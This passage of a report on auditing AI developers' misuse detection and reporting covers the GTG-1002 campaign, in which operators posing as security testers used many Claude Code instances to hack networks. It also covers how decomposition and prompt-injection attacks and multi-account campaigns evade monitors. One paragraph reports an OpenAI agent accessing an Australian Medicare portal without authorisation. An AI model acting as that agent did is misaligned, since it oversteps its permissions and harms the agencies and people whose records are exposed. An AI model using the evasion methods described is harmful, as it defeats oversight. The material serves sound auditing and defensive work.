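Outsiders find misuse that the developer's detectors did not look for. Reports come from users, other companies, journalists and police. Anthropic, for example, gives users an email address for safety issues and has an emergency alert channel for staff who notice potentially harmful use. The assessor collects a year of such reports and traces each one back through the logs. This may reveal that no detector covered the route used, that a detector scored the traffic too low, that a reviewer dismissed a flag, or that the developer had already opened a case before the report arrived. A pattern in these results, such as eight of ten outside reports concerning the same product, shows where the map of misuse routes is wrong.

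The same records allow a rough estimate of the total. Biologists use this method to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose the developer found 200 fraud networks itself in a year, outsiders found 50, and 20 of those were on both lists. The developer found 20 of the outsiders' 50, or 40 per cent. If it found 40 per cent of all networks, its 200 imply a total of 500:

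> estimated total = 200 × 50 ÷ 20 = 500

The two lists together contain 230 networks, so about 270 went undetected. Because only 20 networks appear on both lists, the estimated total has a wide margin of error, from about 370 to 720.

A network belongs on both the developer's list and the outsiders' list only if the developer found it independently. The Cambodian scam network that WhatsApp reported to OpenAI would go only on the outsiders' list, unless OpenAI had already flagged it. Counting it on both would make OpenAI's detection look better than it was.

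The estimate also assumes that networks the developer finds easily are no easier than others for outsiders to find, but they usually are. Suppose there are 1,000 networks, 300 crude and 700 careful. The developer finds 180 of the crude ones and 20 of the careful ones. Outsiders find 30 crude and 20 careful. About 18 crude networks and at most one careful one will be on both lists, and the formula gives about 530, little more than half the true number. The estimate is low because the developer and outsiders both find so few of the careful networks.

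Dependence can also raise the estimate. If the developer bans a network within a day, WhatsApp may never see it, and the overlap shrinks.

Another problem is that offenders adapt, while the method assumes a fixed population whose members don't learn. A fraud group that loses its accounts may move to another developer, or return with new accounts and be counted as a second network. It can also be hard to tell whether two reports concern the same group. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malware, and notes that Microsoft had published a report on the method in July under another name. An assessor would have to find out whether both companies had seen the same operators, and which one saw them first.

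For these reasons, the two-source figure should never decide a stage. It is most useful as a warning. If the developer already knew about only 5 of 50 outside cases, something is wrong with its detection, whatever the exact total is.

### GTG-1002: what a threat report shows about timing

A detection rate is the same whether misuse is flagged in the first hour or the third week. To judge speed, the assessor needs the time to detection, which runs from the first misuse to the first flag.

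Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of a single misuse incident. It concerns a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built a system that used many instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

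| Question about timing | What Anthropic published | What an assessor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| When did the misuse begin? | No date | The first request later linked to the group |
| When did Anthropic notice? | Mid-September 2025 | The time of the first flag, and any earlier flags that reviewers dismissed |
| What led to detection? | The "sustained nature of the attack" | The detector or person responsible, and the score |
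| How far had the group got? | About 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins | The date of each break-in beside the date of the first flag |
| How many accounts were involved? | No number; staff banned accounts as they identified them | Each account, with its first request and the time of its ban |
| When did it stop? | The investigation took ten days | The last request from the last account |

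Without a start date, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how long detection took. Anthropic concedes that the operators' cover story worked long enough for them to launch the campaign. It doesn't say whether the break-ins happened before the first flag or during the ten days of investigation, when accounts that staff had not yet identified may still have been active.

The timing of the attack also suggests how fast detection would have to be. In one example, the AI took one to four hours to find a weakness, break in and explore the network, and in another it took two to six hours to extract a database and sort the contents. The human operators spent no more than 20 minutes on either. A developer that takes a day to notice an attack like this could be too late to protect the first victim but still in time for most of the other 29.

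Anthropic published its findings on 13 November, about two months after detection. It said it had improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and was prototyping early detection systems. An assessor with access could test these improvements by running the saved GTG-1002 traffic through the current detectors and noting how many hours into the campaign the first flag now appears.

Later publications leave similar questions open. The September 2026 report does give a duration for one case, in which criminals spent roughly three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them. These accounts can show how detected offenders behave, but they exclude offenders who escaped notice and may give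 a misleading picture of them.

### Published tests of when monitors raise a flag

Researchers have begun to measure timing in experiments. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 set-ups of monitors, which are separate AI systems that read an agent's work and score how suspicious it is. The tests used about 6,200 artificial transcripts with two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user divides a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The account holder is a victim of this second kind of attack, so the developer shouldn't ban them for it.

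Each harmful transcript has a marked window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 1 is too early to count, and one at message 71 is too late.

| Result for selected monitors, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts | Decomposition attacks | Prompt injection attacks |
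|---|---|---|
| Simple monitor that reads only the agent's current message: flagged at any point | 78% | 82% |
| The same monitor: first flag inside the window | 33% | 62% |
| Monitor that reads the whole conversation but judges the agent's current action: flagged at any point | 94% | 99.7% |
| The same monitor: first flag inside the window | 43% | 95% |

Most of the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks came too early. Pramod and colleagues read 21 of them and found that the monitors had often reacted to preparatory steps, though in one case nothing harmful had happened yet. Whether an early flag is a fault depends on how the developer responds to it. Cutting off a user over an innocent step is a mistake, but a developer may want conversations sent to a reviewer a little early.

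One monitor read the whole conversation and judged what the tasks seemed intended to achieve. It separated harmful from harmless transcripts almost perfectly for decomposition attacks, but barely better than chance for prompt injections. Instructing the monitor to judge the agent's actions fixed this with almost no drawback. A good result for one type of misuse is therefore poor evidence about another, which supports the scale's requirement to test each type separately.

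The figures are probably optimistic for real traffic. A single AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools they used, and AI raters marked where the harm began in the decomposition transcripts. When two models rated the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message in only 67.5 per cent of them. Pramod and colleagues also warn that the results do not measure robustness against a determined adversary.

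### Misuse spread over accounts or over time

GTG-1002 divided its work among many sessions, and the invented fraud group at the start used eleven accounts. A detector that scores one conversation at a time can miss both. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group contains several moderately suspicious requests, a second AI model reads them together.

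One test used 50 simulated attacks based on hacking exercises. Each attack was spread over separate accounts and hidden among ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions, and it counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, a new monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of attacks and wrongly refused 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75 per cent with a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66 per cent of attacks and the standard one 55 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 per cent.

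At a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85 per cent of attacks in the larger traffic, with false alarms on 4.3 per cent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor would have raised false alarms on 9 per cent to catch as many. Brown and colleagues conclude that memory helps but does not solve the problem, and that its advantage narrows as traffic grows. Real traffic probably contains far more than a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one. However, both monitors ran on a small model from April 2025, and a current one might do better.

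Comparing accounts can make an even larger difference for distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), monitors that examined each account separately caught essentially none of the campaigns spread over many accounts. A monitor that looked for accounts whose topics shifted together caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with about 2 per cent false alarms, and padded ones in 50 to 96 per cent. Because this monitor detects coordination rather than intent, it cannot distinguish an honest customer who compares models from ten accounts from someone copying them.

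Other misuse becomes visible only over time. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can seem harmless alone but form part of a more worrying pattern within or across conversations. To test for this, the assessor has to sample accounts instead of conversations and read several months of each. The limits are then much weaker: if the assessor reads 500 accounts and finds no misuse, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6 per cent, or 12,000 out of 2 million accounts. Seeded tests are more practical here. The assessor can run a few slow frauds over six weeks, some on one account and some on several, and record the day each is first flagged.

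All of this depends on how long the developer keeps its logs. The Frontier Model Forum considers retained logs an inexpensive way to find patterns that real-time detection misses, but notes that users may not want the company to keep their conversations. If a slow fraud takes longer to unfold than the developer keeps its logs, the map should show that as a gap.

### The cost of false alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks small in an experiment produces a very large number of false flags in real traffic. Across 10 million conversations, the 10 per cent rate that Pramod and colleagues allow would produce a million false flags, and the 1.5 per cent rate in the test by Brown and colleagues would produce about 150,000. The developer in the sampling example has 14,000 false flags, or 0.14 per cent, and its reviewers would still need nearly 1,200 hours a month to check them at five minutes each.

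Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items make a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be in real traffic, where misuse is rare, as *SITO* points out. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. In a test with 10,000 items of each kind, 98 per cent of its flags are right. In 10 million conversations of which 10,000 are misuse, it raises 9,500 true flags and about 200,000 false ones, so fewer than 5 per cent are right. An assessor who receives a developer's test results should ask what share of the test items was harmful and recalculate the percentage of correct flags for real traffic.

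The assessor should also decide before the test what counts as a false alarm, since the same flags could otherwise count for or against the developer. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, on most AI models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the conversations in which it had refused at the first harmful step. The researchers treat these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. In an audit of misuse detection, many of them would be correct. A man who asks for help with a shooting and is refused may still be planning it, so a reviewer should read the conversation.

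False alarms are best measured on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous requests, compares systems partly by how often they refused real requests in the first week after deployment. That rate includes correct refusals, so it sets an upper limit on the share of traffic a system wrongly blocks. An assessor can ask for the same weekly figure for every detector on the map and report it beside the detection rate. If a developer raises its detection rate from 85 to 95 per cent just before an audit, the assessor can tell from the weekly figures whether it improved the detector or only lowered the threshold.

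## Testing whether cases are recorded, escalated and reported

A flag is useful only if someone acts on it, but staff can lose track of one at any point. It may wait in a queue until the system deletes it, or a manager may approve a report to the police that nobody sends. To find such failures, the assessor follows individual cases through the developer's systems, compares the case register with the reports that were sent, re-decides some cases that staff have already decided, and checks that staff made the changes they agreed to.

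### Following cases in both directions

The assessor first traces a sample of flags through to closure, drawing the sample from the detectors' log because the case register omits flags that never became cases. For each flag, the assessor notes when a person first opened it, what they decided and why, whether anyone considered reporting it outside the company, and how the matter ended.

Suppose the assessor samples 93 flags. Reviewers dismissed 60 with a written reason and opened cases for 26. The system automatically closed another five after 14 days because nobody had read them, and the last two have no record after the flag itself. If the developer raises 20,000 flags a month, a rate of five in 93 means that about 1,100 expire unread, even though the developer could truthfully say that its reviewers follow the procedure on every flag they read.

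The assessor then works backward from each outside report to the first flag. For example, a report to the police dated 20 May might quote a conversation from 18 May, and the case file would show a response within two days. If the log shows that the detector flagged the same account twice in March and a reviewer dismissed both flags, the developer's first chance to act came two months earlier than the case file indicates. The assessor would want to know why the reviewer dismissed them.

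Another good starting point is the emergency requests for user data that authorities send to developers such as OpenAI. For each request, an assessor could check whether the developer had already flagged the user and what staff had done about it. Some requests may concern missing people or victims, so an earlier flag doesn't prove that staff should have made a referral. But the requests include users whom the developer never reported, and an assessor who started from the developer's own reports would miss them.

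### Matching the register to the reports sent

A register entry marked "reported" is a claim by whoever filled it in. The assessor compares these entries with copies of the reports and, where possible, with receipts from the recipients.

Comparing totals can hide missing reports because one case can produce several reports, as with OpenAI's child-safety figures. Suppose a register marks 40 cases as reported and the folder of sent reports contains 46. The assessor matches each report to a case number and finds that eight are follow-ups and two concern cases that the register lists as closed without a report. The remaining 36 each match a different case marked as reported, so four of the 40 cases have no report.

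The assessor should then ask about all six mismatches. Someone may have phoned the police about the four cases without recording the call, which is a record-keeping fault. If nobody contacted the police, the developer failed to report the cases and may need to send four late reports that day.

### Deciding cases a second time

To test investigation and outside reporting, stage 4 requires an outsider to re-decide a sample of cases. The reviewer should see the conversations, the account history and anything else staff had at the time. The file should not include the original severity rating, the decision on referral, the staff discussion or any later news about the user. It should also leave out whether staff banned the account, because the reviewer would infer from a ban that someone took the case seriously.

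The reviewer first records a severity rating, then records whether the case met the reporting criteria in force on the day of the developer's decision. A second reviewer does the same independently. If they disagree, a third resolves the disagreement before anyone looks at what the developer decided.

Suppose a developer closed 50 serious cases last year. The assessors decide each one again and find that 12 met the reporting test. The developer had reported nine of those, or 75 per cent. The illustrative scale requires 95 per cent for stage 4, so the developer would have had to report all 12 to reach it.

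The assessors next find out what happened in the other three cases. In the first, nobody compared the facts with the reporting criteria. In the second, staff made the comparison but decided against a report because the user hadn't named a target. In the third, a manager approved a report, but the employee assigned to send it went on leave before doing so. A required field in the case form would prevent the first failure, a clearer rule would prevent the second, and an automatic reminder would prevent the third.

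This developer can still keep stage 3, which requires only that staff applied the criteria and met the deadline whenever they decided to report. The second case passes even though the assessors disagree with the decision. The other two fail, but they make up 4 per cent of the 50 cases, and the scale allows up to 5 per cent to fail when the assessor has read every case.

If the assessors would have sent only seven of the developer's nine reports, the developer missed five cases rather than three. The result is also less certain if the 50 cases were a random sample from a much larger number, because the share of reportable cases that the developer reported across all of them could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 91 per cent.

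The selection of the 50 cases also depends on the developer's own severity ratings, so the assessors would never see a threat that a reviewer had marked as minor. They therefore re-rate a sample of the minor cases too. If the register holds 1,950 minor cases and the assessors find one serious case in a sample of 93, the best estimate is that about 21 of the 1,950 are serious. The true number could be anywhere from one to more than a hundred, so the assessors have good reason to read more of them.

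### When the deadline starts

Suppose a detector flags a case on day 0. An investigator confirms misuse on day 9, the legal team classifies it as a reportable incident on day 14, and the developer reports it on day 20. The developer must report within 15 days of discovery, as in California.

| Event that counts as discovery | Report due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, day 0 | Day 15 | Five days late |
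| Confirmation, day 9 | Day 24 | Four days early |
| Classification, day 14 | Day 29 | Nine days early |

Confirmation is the most sensible of the three starting points, unless somebody clearly knew earlier. Starting at the flag is too strict because most flags are false alarms and no person has yet learned anything, while starting at classification would let the developer give itself more time by leaving cases with the legal team. If a reviewer read the conversation on day 2 and wrote "this is definitely fraud, he has the money", the assessor could reasonably start from day 2 instead of confirmation, and the report would be three days late.

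A developer can also delay confirmation, so the audit needs a separate limit on the time from flag to confirmation. The assessor should check how much of those nine days went to investigation, such as tracing linked accounts, and how much to waiting in a queue.

Under a 72-hour limit, as in New York and Illinois, the incident report is late whichever starting point is used. Even counting from classification, it was due on day 17. The audit report should therefore give all four dates as well as the verdict, so that readers who prefer another starting point can work out the result.

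An incident in Australia shows that a reporting delay can depend heavily on whether it is measured from the incident or from its discovery. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Although this was the agent's own action and not misuse by a user, it is still a good test of reporting delay because the developer must also notice, confirm and report misuse. OpenAI later apologised and named four Australian agencies that its models had accessed in June, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

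Only the months of access and discovery are available, so the delays can only be estimated. OpenAI took between 32 and 91 days to discover the access, and then between 10 and 40 days to notify the government. It would have met a 15-day limit only if it discovered the access on 26 August or later, and it would have missed a 72-hour limit in any case. These limits are used only for comparison, because New York's law was not yet in force and California's covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

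An assessor would ask for the exact day in August, and for any earlier sign that an engineer saw and didn't pursue. The assessor would also ask what staff were doing until 10 September. They may have needed time to find out which records the agent had opened. But an agency can start protecting its systems as soon as it hears of a likely break-in, so a developer's procedure should allow a short first notice, with the details to follow.

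### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations, and human reviewers read them. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) says the systems flagged them more than once. Financial Express, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the case. Some saw a possible real threat and wanted to tell the Canadian police, while others doubted that the messages met the standard for doing so. The company's leaders decided not to refer the case to the police, and OpenAI banned the account.

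On 10 February 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and brother at home, according to police. She then went to the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, where she killed a staff member and five children before shooting herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

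According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI said it referred users to the police when a case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning in the suspect's case. The company had previously described its rule more loosely. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* summarizes an earlier company post as saying that reviewers "can" report a person who poses an imminent threat, which leaves open whether they must.

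OpenAI had changed its criteria by the time of the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that it had begun working with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago". Under the revised criteria, a user might qualify for referral without having discussed a target, a means and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today. She also wrote that the user had opened a second account. OpenAI had a system meant to catch banned users who return, but it found this account only after the user's name became public.

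OpenAI's public description from April 2026 is equally flexible and refers to "harm to others" without the words "serious physical". According to the description, investigators assess the more serious cases using structured criteria. Flexible criteria should catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but they make decisions harder to audit because two careful assessors are more likely to disagree. A file of past decisions and the reasons for them would help both reviewers and assessors.

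British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province and the local school district allege negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. They want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent this from happening again. They say one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack.

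Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* reports that victims' families have brought their own suits in California. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss those suits, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where damages would probably be much lower. Altman had apologised in April for not alerting the police. The article also reports an allegation by the families' lawyers that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands".

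OpenAI has refused to show the conversations to the province. It has also gone to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). More than eight months after the attack, a regulator with legal powers was still arguing over access. An auditor has no such powers, so the contract's terms on access to closed cases are even more important.

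### What an audit in late 2025 could have found

Auditors examining OpenAI's referrals in November 2025, five months after the ban and three months before the attack, might have missed this case. If OpenAI had banned 2,000 accounts for violence that year and the auditors had drawn 93 at random, the chance of drawing this one would have been under 5 per cent. They would have had a much better chance of finding it if they had asked for every case in which staff discussed a referral and decided against it. A case that a dozen people debate is probably near the threshold for referral, where mistakes are most likely.

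With the file open, the auditors could have checked whether the leaders who made the decision were the people named in the procedure, which criterion they applied and whether they recorded the objections. They could also have decided the case again. What they would have concluded is impossible to say, because the conversations are not public and the employees who read them disagreed. Two auditors might well have disagreed too. Even so, they could have written a useful finding:

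> Staff disagreed over whether a user who described gun violence for several days posed an imminent risk. The written criteria do not cover users who name no target or date, so similar cases may get different decisions.

O'Leary's phrase "several months ago" may mean that work on the revised criteria began before November. If the new criteria were in use by then, the auditors could also have asked whether anyone had applied them to serious cases closed under the old ones. By OpenAI's own account, the June case would have qualified under the new criteria. Of everything an audit might have done, asking this seems the most likely to have led to a referral before the attack.

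In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked Altman for such a review, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Solomon said that Altman had agreed, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit. A developer that changes its referral criteria should routinely reassess past cases, starting with the most serious closed ones. Outsiders would then need to decide a sample of these cases again, since staff who review their own past decisions have a reason to confirm them.

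The auditors could also have tested whether banned users could return, by getting a test account banned and opening another with the same payment card or device. It is doubtful that this would have led them to the user's second account, which may not have existed yet. O'Leary doesn't say when the user opened it.

No audit could have established that this user would kill anyone. The auditors would have had a file on someone who wrote about gun violence, along with many similar files on people who never hurt anybody. They would not have known that local police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms from it. An audit also could not have shown that a referral would have stopped the attack. The police might have connected her writing with this history and acted, or they might only have visited her again. That question is now before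 the court in San Francisco.

Anyone who judges the decision today knows the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The same is true of the people who made OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account. A better test of the new criteria would be to change the identifying details in the June conversations, mix them with 30 violent but harmless ones, and give the set to reviewers who don't recognise the case. If only half of the reviewers would refer the case, the change in criteria has achieved less than the company believes.

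### How low the threshold for a referral should be

The strongest reason to lower the threshold for reporting is that developers and police have different information about the same person. A developer sees what someone writes but usually doesn't know whether they own a gun or have a history with the police. Officers who receive a worrying conversation can check both within minutes. Banning the person does little in the meantime, because the developer can no longer see what they write, they are no less dangerous, and they can open another account. It also seems wrong to many people for a company's executives to decide in private whether to report someone. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies.

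But a lower threshold would expose more innocent people. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 accounts with violent content in a quarter, and 20 of the users are planning an attack. These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Users referred | 200 | 2,000 |
| Real plans among them | 12 | 17 |
| Real plans missed | 8 | 3 |
| Referred users who were planning nothing | 188 | 1,983 |

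The lower threshold finds five more plans. For each extra plan, the police also receive the private conversations of about 360 people who were planning nothing. Some of those people write crime fiction, and others are angry or ill and confide in a chatbot because they don't want to tell anyone they know. If they learn that such conversations go to the police, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it might have persuaded to seek help.

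A wrongful referral can do serious harm. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the case of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. The referral may have saved the child, but the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. An assessor can check this kind of complaint by comparing the report with the full conversation and judging whether anything left out would have changed how a police officer read it.

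Authorities can also handle only so many reports, as the flood of defensive reports from banks shows. OpenAI makes around 200 referrals a quarter, which is probably well below that limit. It sends roughly 300 times as many child-safety reports, but those go to a national centre whose staff sort them before the police get involved. There is no such centre for threats of violence, so a local force may receive a message from a company it has never dealt with, about a resident it may have to find that night.

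Lowering the threshold moderately seems justified when a user shows several signs of danger but hasn't spelled out a plan, and OpenAI says it has done roughly this. Lowering it much further would be hard to defend without a recipient that can quietly check police records before deciding whether to send anyone to the user's home. The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what the recipient does first. Many people would accept 360 database checks to find one planned attack, but far fewer would accept 360 visits by armed officers.

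An audit can supply evidence about where to set the threshold for referring users to the police, but setting it isn't the assessors' job. The assessors can review the same sample of cases twice, once under the current criteria and once under a lower threshold, and publish how many more users the developer would refer. If the police are willing, they could add how many earlier referrals led them to someone dangerous.

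### What a count of referrals leaves out

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot check the number.

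To support its claim, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One was about the Brazilian farmer, who left custody on 13 August after 54 days. If he was in custody throughout, his detention began around 20 June, so the referral came before the third quarter and isn't one of the 200. The other was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Both stories may be good examples of what referrals can do, but they are weak evidence of the effects of those 200.

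An assessor with access could replace the single figure with several more informative ones. For the same quarter, the developer would give the number of cases staff considered referring, how many they referred, and how many they decided not to refer. It would count users and reports separately, so that a follow-up message to the FBI isn't mistaken for a report about a second person. The assessor would add the share of reportable cases that staff missed, estimated from the re-decided sample, and the usual time from first human review to referral.

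Without these, a rise to 400 referrals next quarter would be as hard to interpret as the rise in OpenAI's child-safety reports. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is planned for early 2027 and would cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to any particular measure.

### Checking that promised changes happened

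After a serious case, staff usually agree on changes, and someone later marks them as complete. The assessor takes a sample of the changes marked complete and checks whether each one is in place in the live system. Suppose 26 out of 30 are. A later software update reversed two, and managers closed the other two when the employee responsible left. The developer's tracking would still show all 30 as done. The assessor should also compare the original deadlines with the current ones, because staff can keep a change from showing as overdue by repeatedly postponing its deadline.

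O'Leary's letter is a convenient list of promised changes to practise on. Solomon complained at the time that he had seen no detailed plan for carrying them out, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. An assessor could test them as follows:

| What OpenAI promised | How an assessor could test it |
|---|---|
| Direct points of contact with Canadian police | Ask a reviewer on a night shift to find the right contact for a small town, and confirm with the police that the contact works |
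| Better detection of banned users who return | Get ten test accounts banned, reopen them with different combinations of the same card, device and writing style, and see how many the system finds |
| Periodic review of the automated thresholds for violence | Read the dated reviews, and check that staff looked at conversations that scored just below the threshold |
| More flexible referral criteria | Give reviewers invented cases in which the target, the means or the date is missing |
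| Local support for users in distress | Start conversations from several Canadian provinces and call the helplines that ChatGPT suggests |

In April 2026, Solomon said Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. Protocols are documents, so they could support stage 2 at most on the illustrative scale. To support a higher stage, the institute would need closed cases to re-decide and permission to run tests like these.

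## Working out the score, checking its reliability and preventing gaming

After the tests, an assessor must turn dozens of findings into five stages. In each area, the assessor starts at stage 1 and moves up until the developer misses a core requirement. The table shows the result for an invented developer that meets every ordinary requirement up to the stage it reaches in each area, so none of its stages is provisional.

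| Area | Findings that decided the stage | Evidence for the stage | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classifiers scored at least 99.2 per cent of requests on every route on all ten days. The developer has never estimated how much misuse its flags miss. | Sampled operating records | 3 |
| Investigation | Reviewers followed the procedure in 92 of 93 cases and all 93 dismissed flags. An outsider who re-decided new samples agreed on only 84 per cent of the cases. | Sampled operating records | 3 |
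| Case records | The register has every required field, but 6 of 93 banned accounts have no complete entry. | Document | 2 |
| Outside reporting | Staff reported two frauds to the police last year. The developer has no written reporting criteria. | Document | 1 |
| Learning from cases | Staff finished 39 of 40 reviews on time and gave every agreed change an owner and a deadline. The new safeguards stopped the original misuse in only six of ten tests. | Sampled operating records | 3 |

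Someone who wants a single number can get three different ones from this profile:

- The average is (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 3) ÷ 5 = 2.4.
- The lowest area is 1.
- The average with double weight on outside reporting is (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 3) ÷ 6 = 2.2.

A regulator or customer who wants to know whether the arrangements fail anywhere should use the lowest-scoring area. The average is better for a developer's board that wants to know whether a year of work has achieved anything, because it rises when any area improves. A police fraud unit that depends on developers' reports would learn more from the stage for outside reporting alone than from the weighted average. Doubling the weight on outside reporting lowers that average by only 0.2, and the weight would have to be more than three times that of each other area before the average fell below 2.

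An average gives a quick fix the same weight as a slow one. This developer could raise its average to 2.6 either by writing reporting criteria or by spending a year getting detection to stage 4, but only writing the criteria would raise the score of its weakest area.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a general argument for using the minimum. They grade audits of AI agents on three kinds of independence, and reason that if an adversary can get an undeserved result by attacking any one of them, a combined grade above the lowest overstates the protection. They also point out that this rule has a weakness, because it treats equal grades on different scales as equally bad. For example, if someone split stage 1 for outside reporting into two stages and the invented developer qualified for the higher one, its lowest area would rise from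 stage 1 to stage 2 although nothing at the company had changed.

### When a requirement is unverified

Suppose the assessor runs out of time before comparing the classifiers' logs with the server logs, and so can't tell whether the developer meets the core requirement for stage 3 in detection. The assessor then works out the stage twice, once as if the developer had failed the requirement and once ignoring the requirement, and reports detection as stage 2 to 3.

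| Result | With every requirement checked | With the stage 3 detection requirement unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Lowest area | 1 | 1 |
| Double weight on outside reporting | 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.2 |

The gap doesn't affect a reader who uses the lowest area's score. It would if the unchecked requirement were the one for stage 1 in outside reporting, because the lowest score would then be 0 to 1. A single gap can also produce a wider range. If the developer had met both stage 4 requirements for detection, the missing check would leave the detection score at 2 to 4.

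*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method in a maturity model for AI agent software. It gives the lower end of the range as the headline rating, so that missing evidence never raises a rating, and labels the result "undetermined" so that readers don't mistake it for a failure.

A range is fair when the assessor had no opportunity to check. If the developer refused to open its logs, it should get the lower stage of the range, marked "not shown". Readers shouldn't rank a developer scored "2 to 3" below one scored "3", since the two may be equal.

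### Whether two assessors would agree

A stage is of little use if another competent assessor would have awarded a different one. To check this, two assessors can judge the same requirements separately and compare their answers before discussing them. For example, if each marks 28 of 40 requirements as met and they agree on 32 of the 40 judgements, their rate of agreement is 80%.

| | Second assessor: met | Second assessor: not met | Total |
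|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: met | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| First assessor: not met | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 28 | 12 | 40 |

They agree on 80 per cent, but some of that is luck. Two people who each marked 70 per cent of requirements as met at random would both say "met" 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "not met" 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 42 per cent the assessors achieved:

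> kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. There is no natural pass mark, but Naik and colleagues use a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and label a rating "experimental" if its alpha is below 0.667, the lowest value Krippendorff accepted even for tentative conclusions. The two assessors' alpha would be about 0.53, which is below that threshold. Forty requirements are also too few for a precise estimate, and the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.82.

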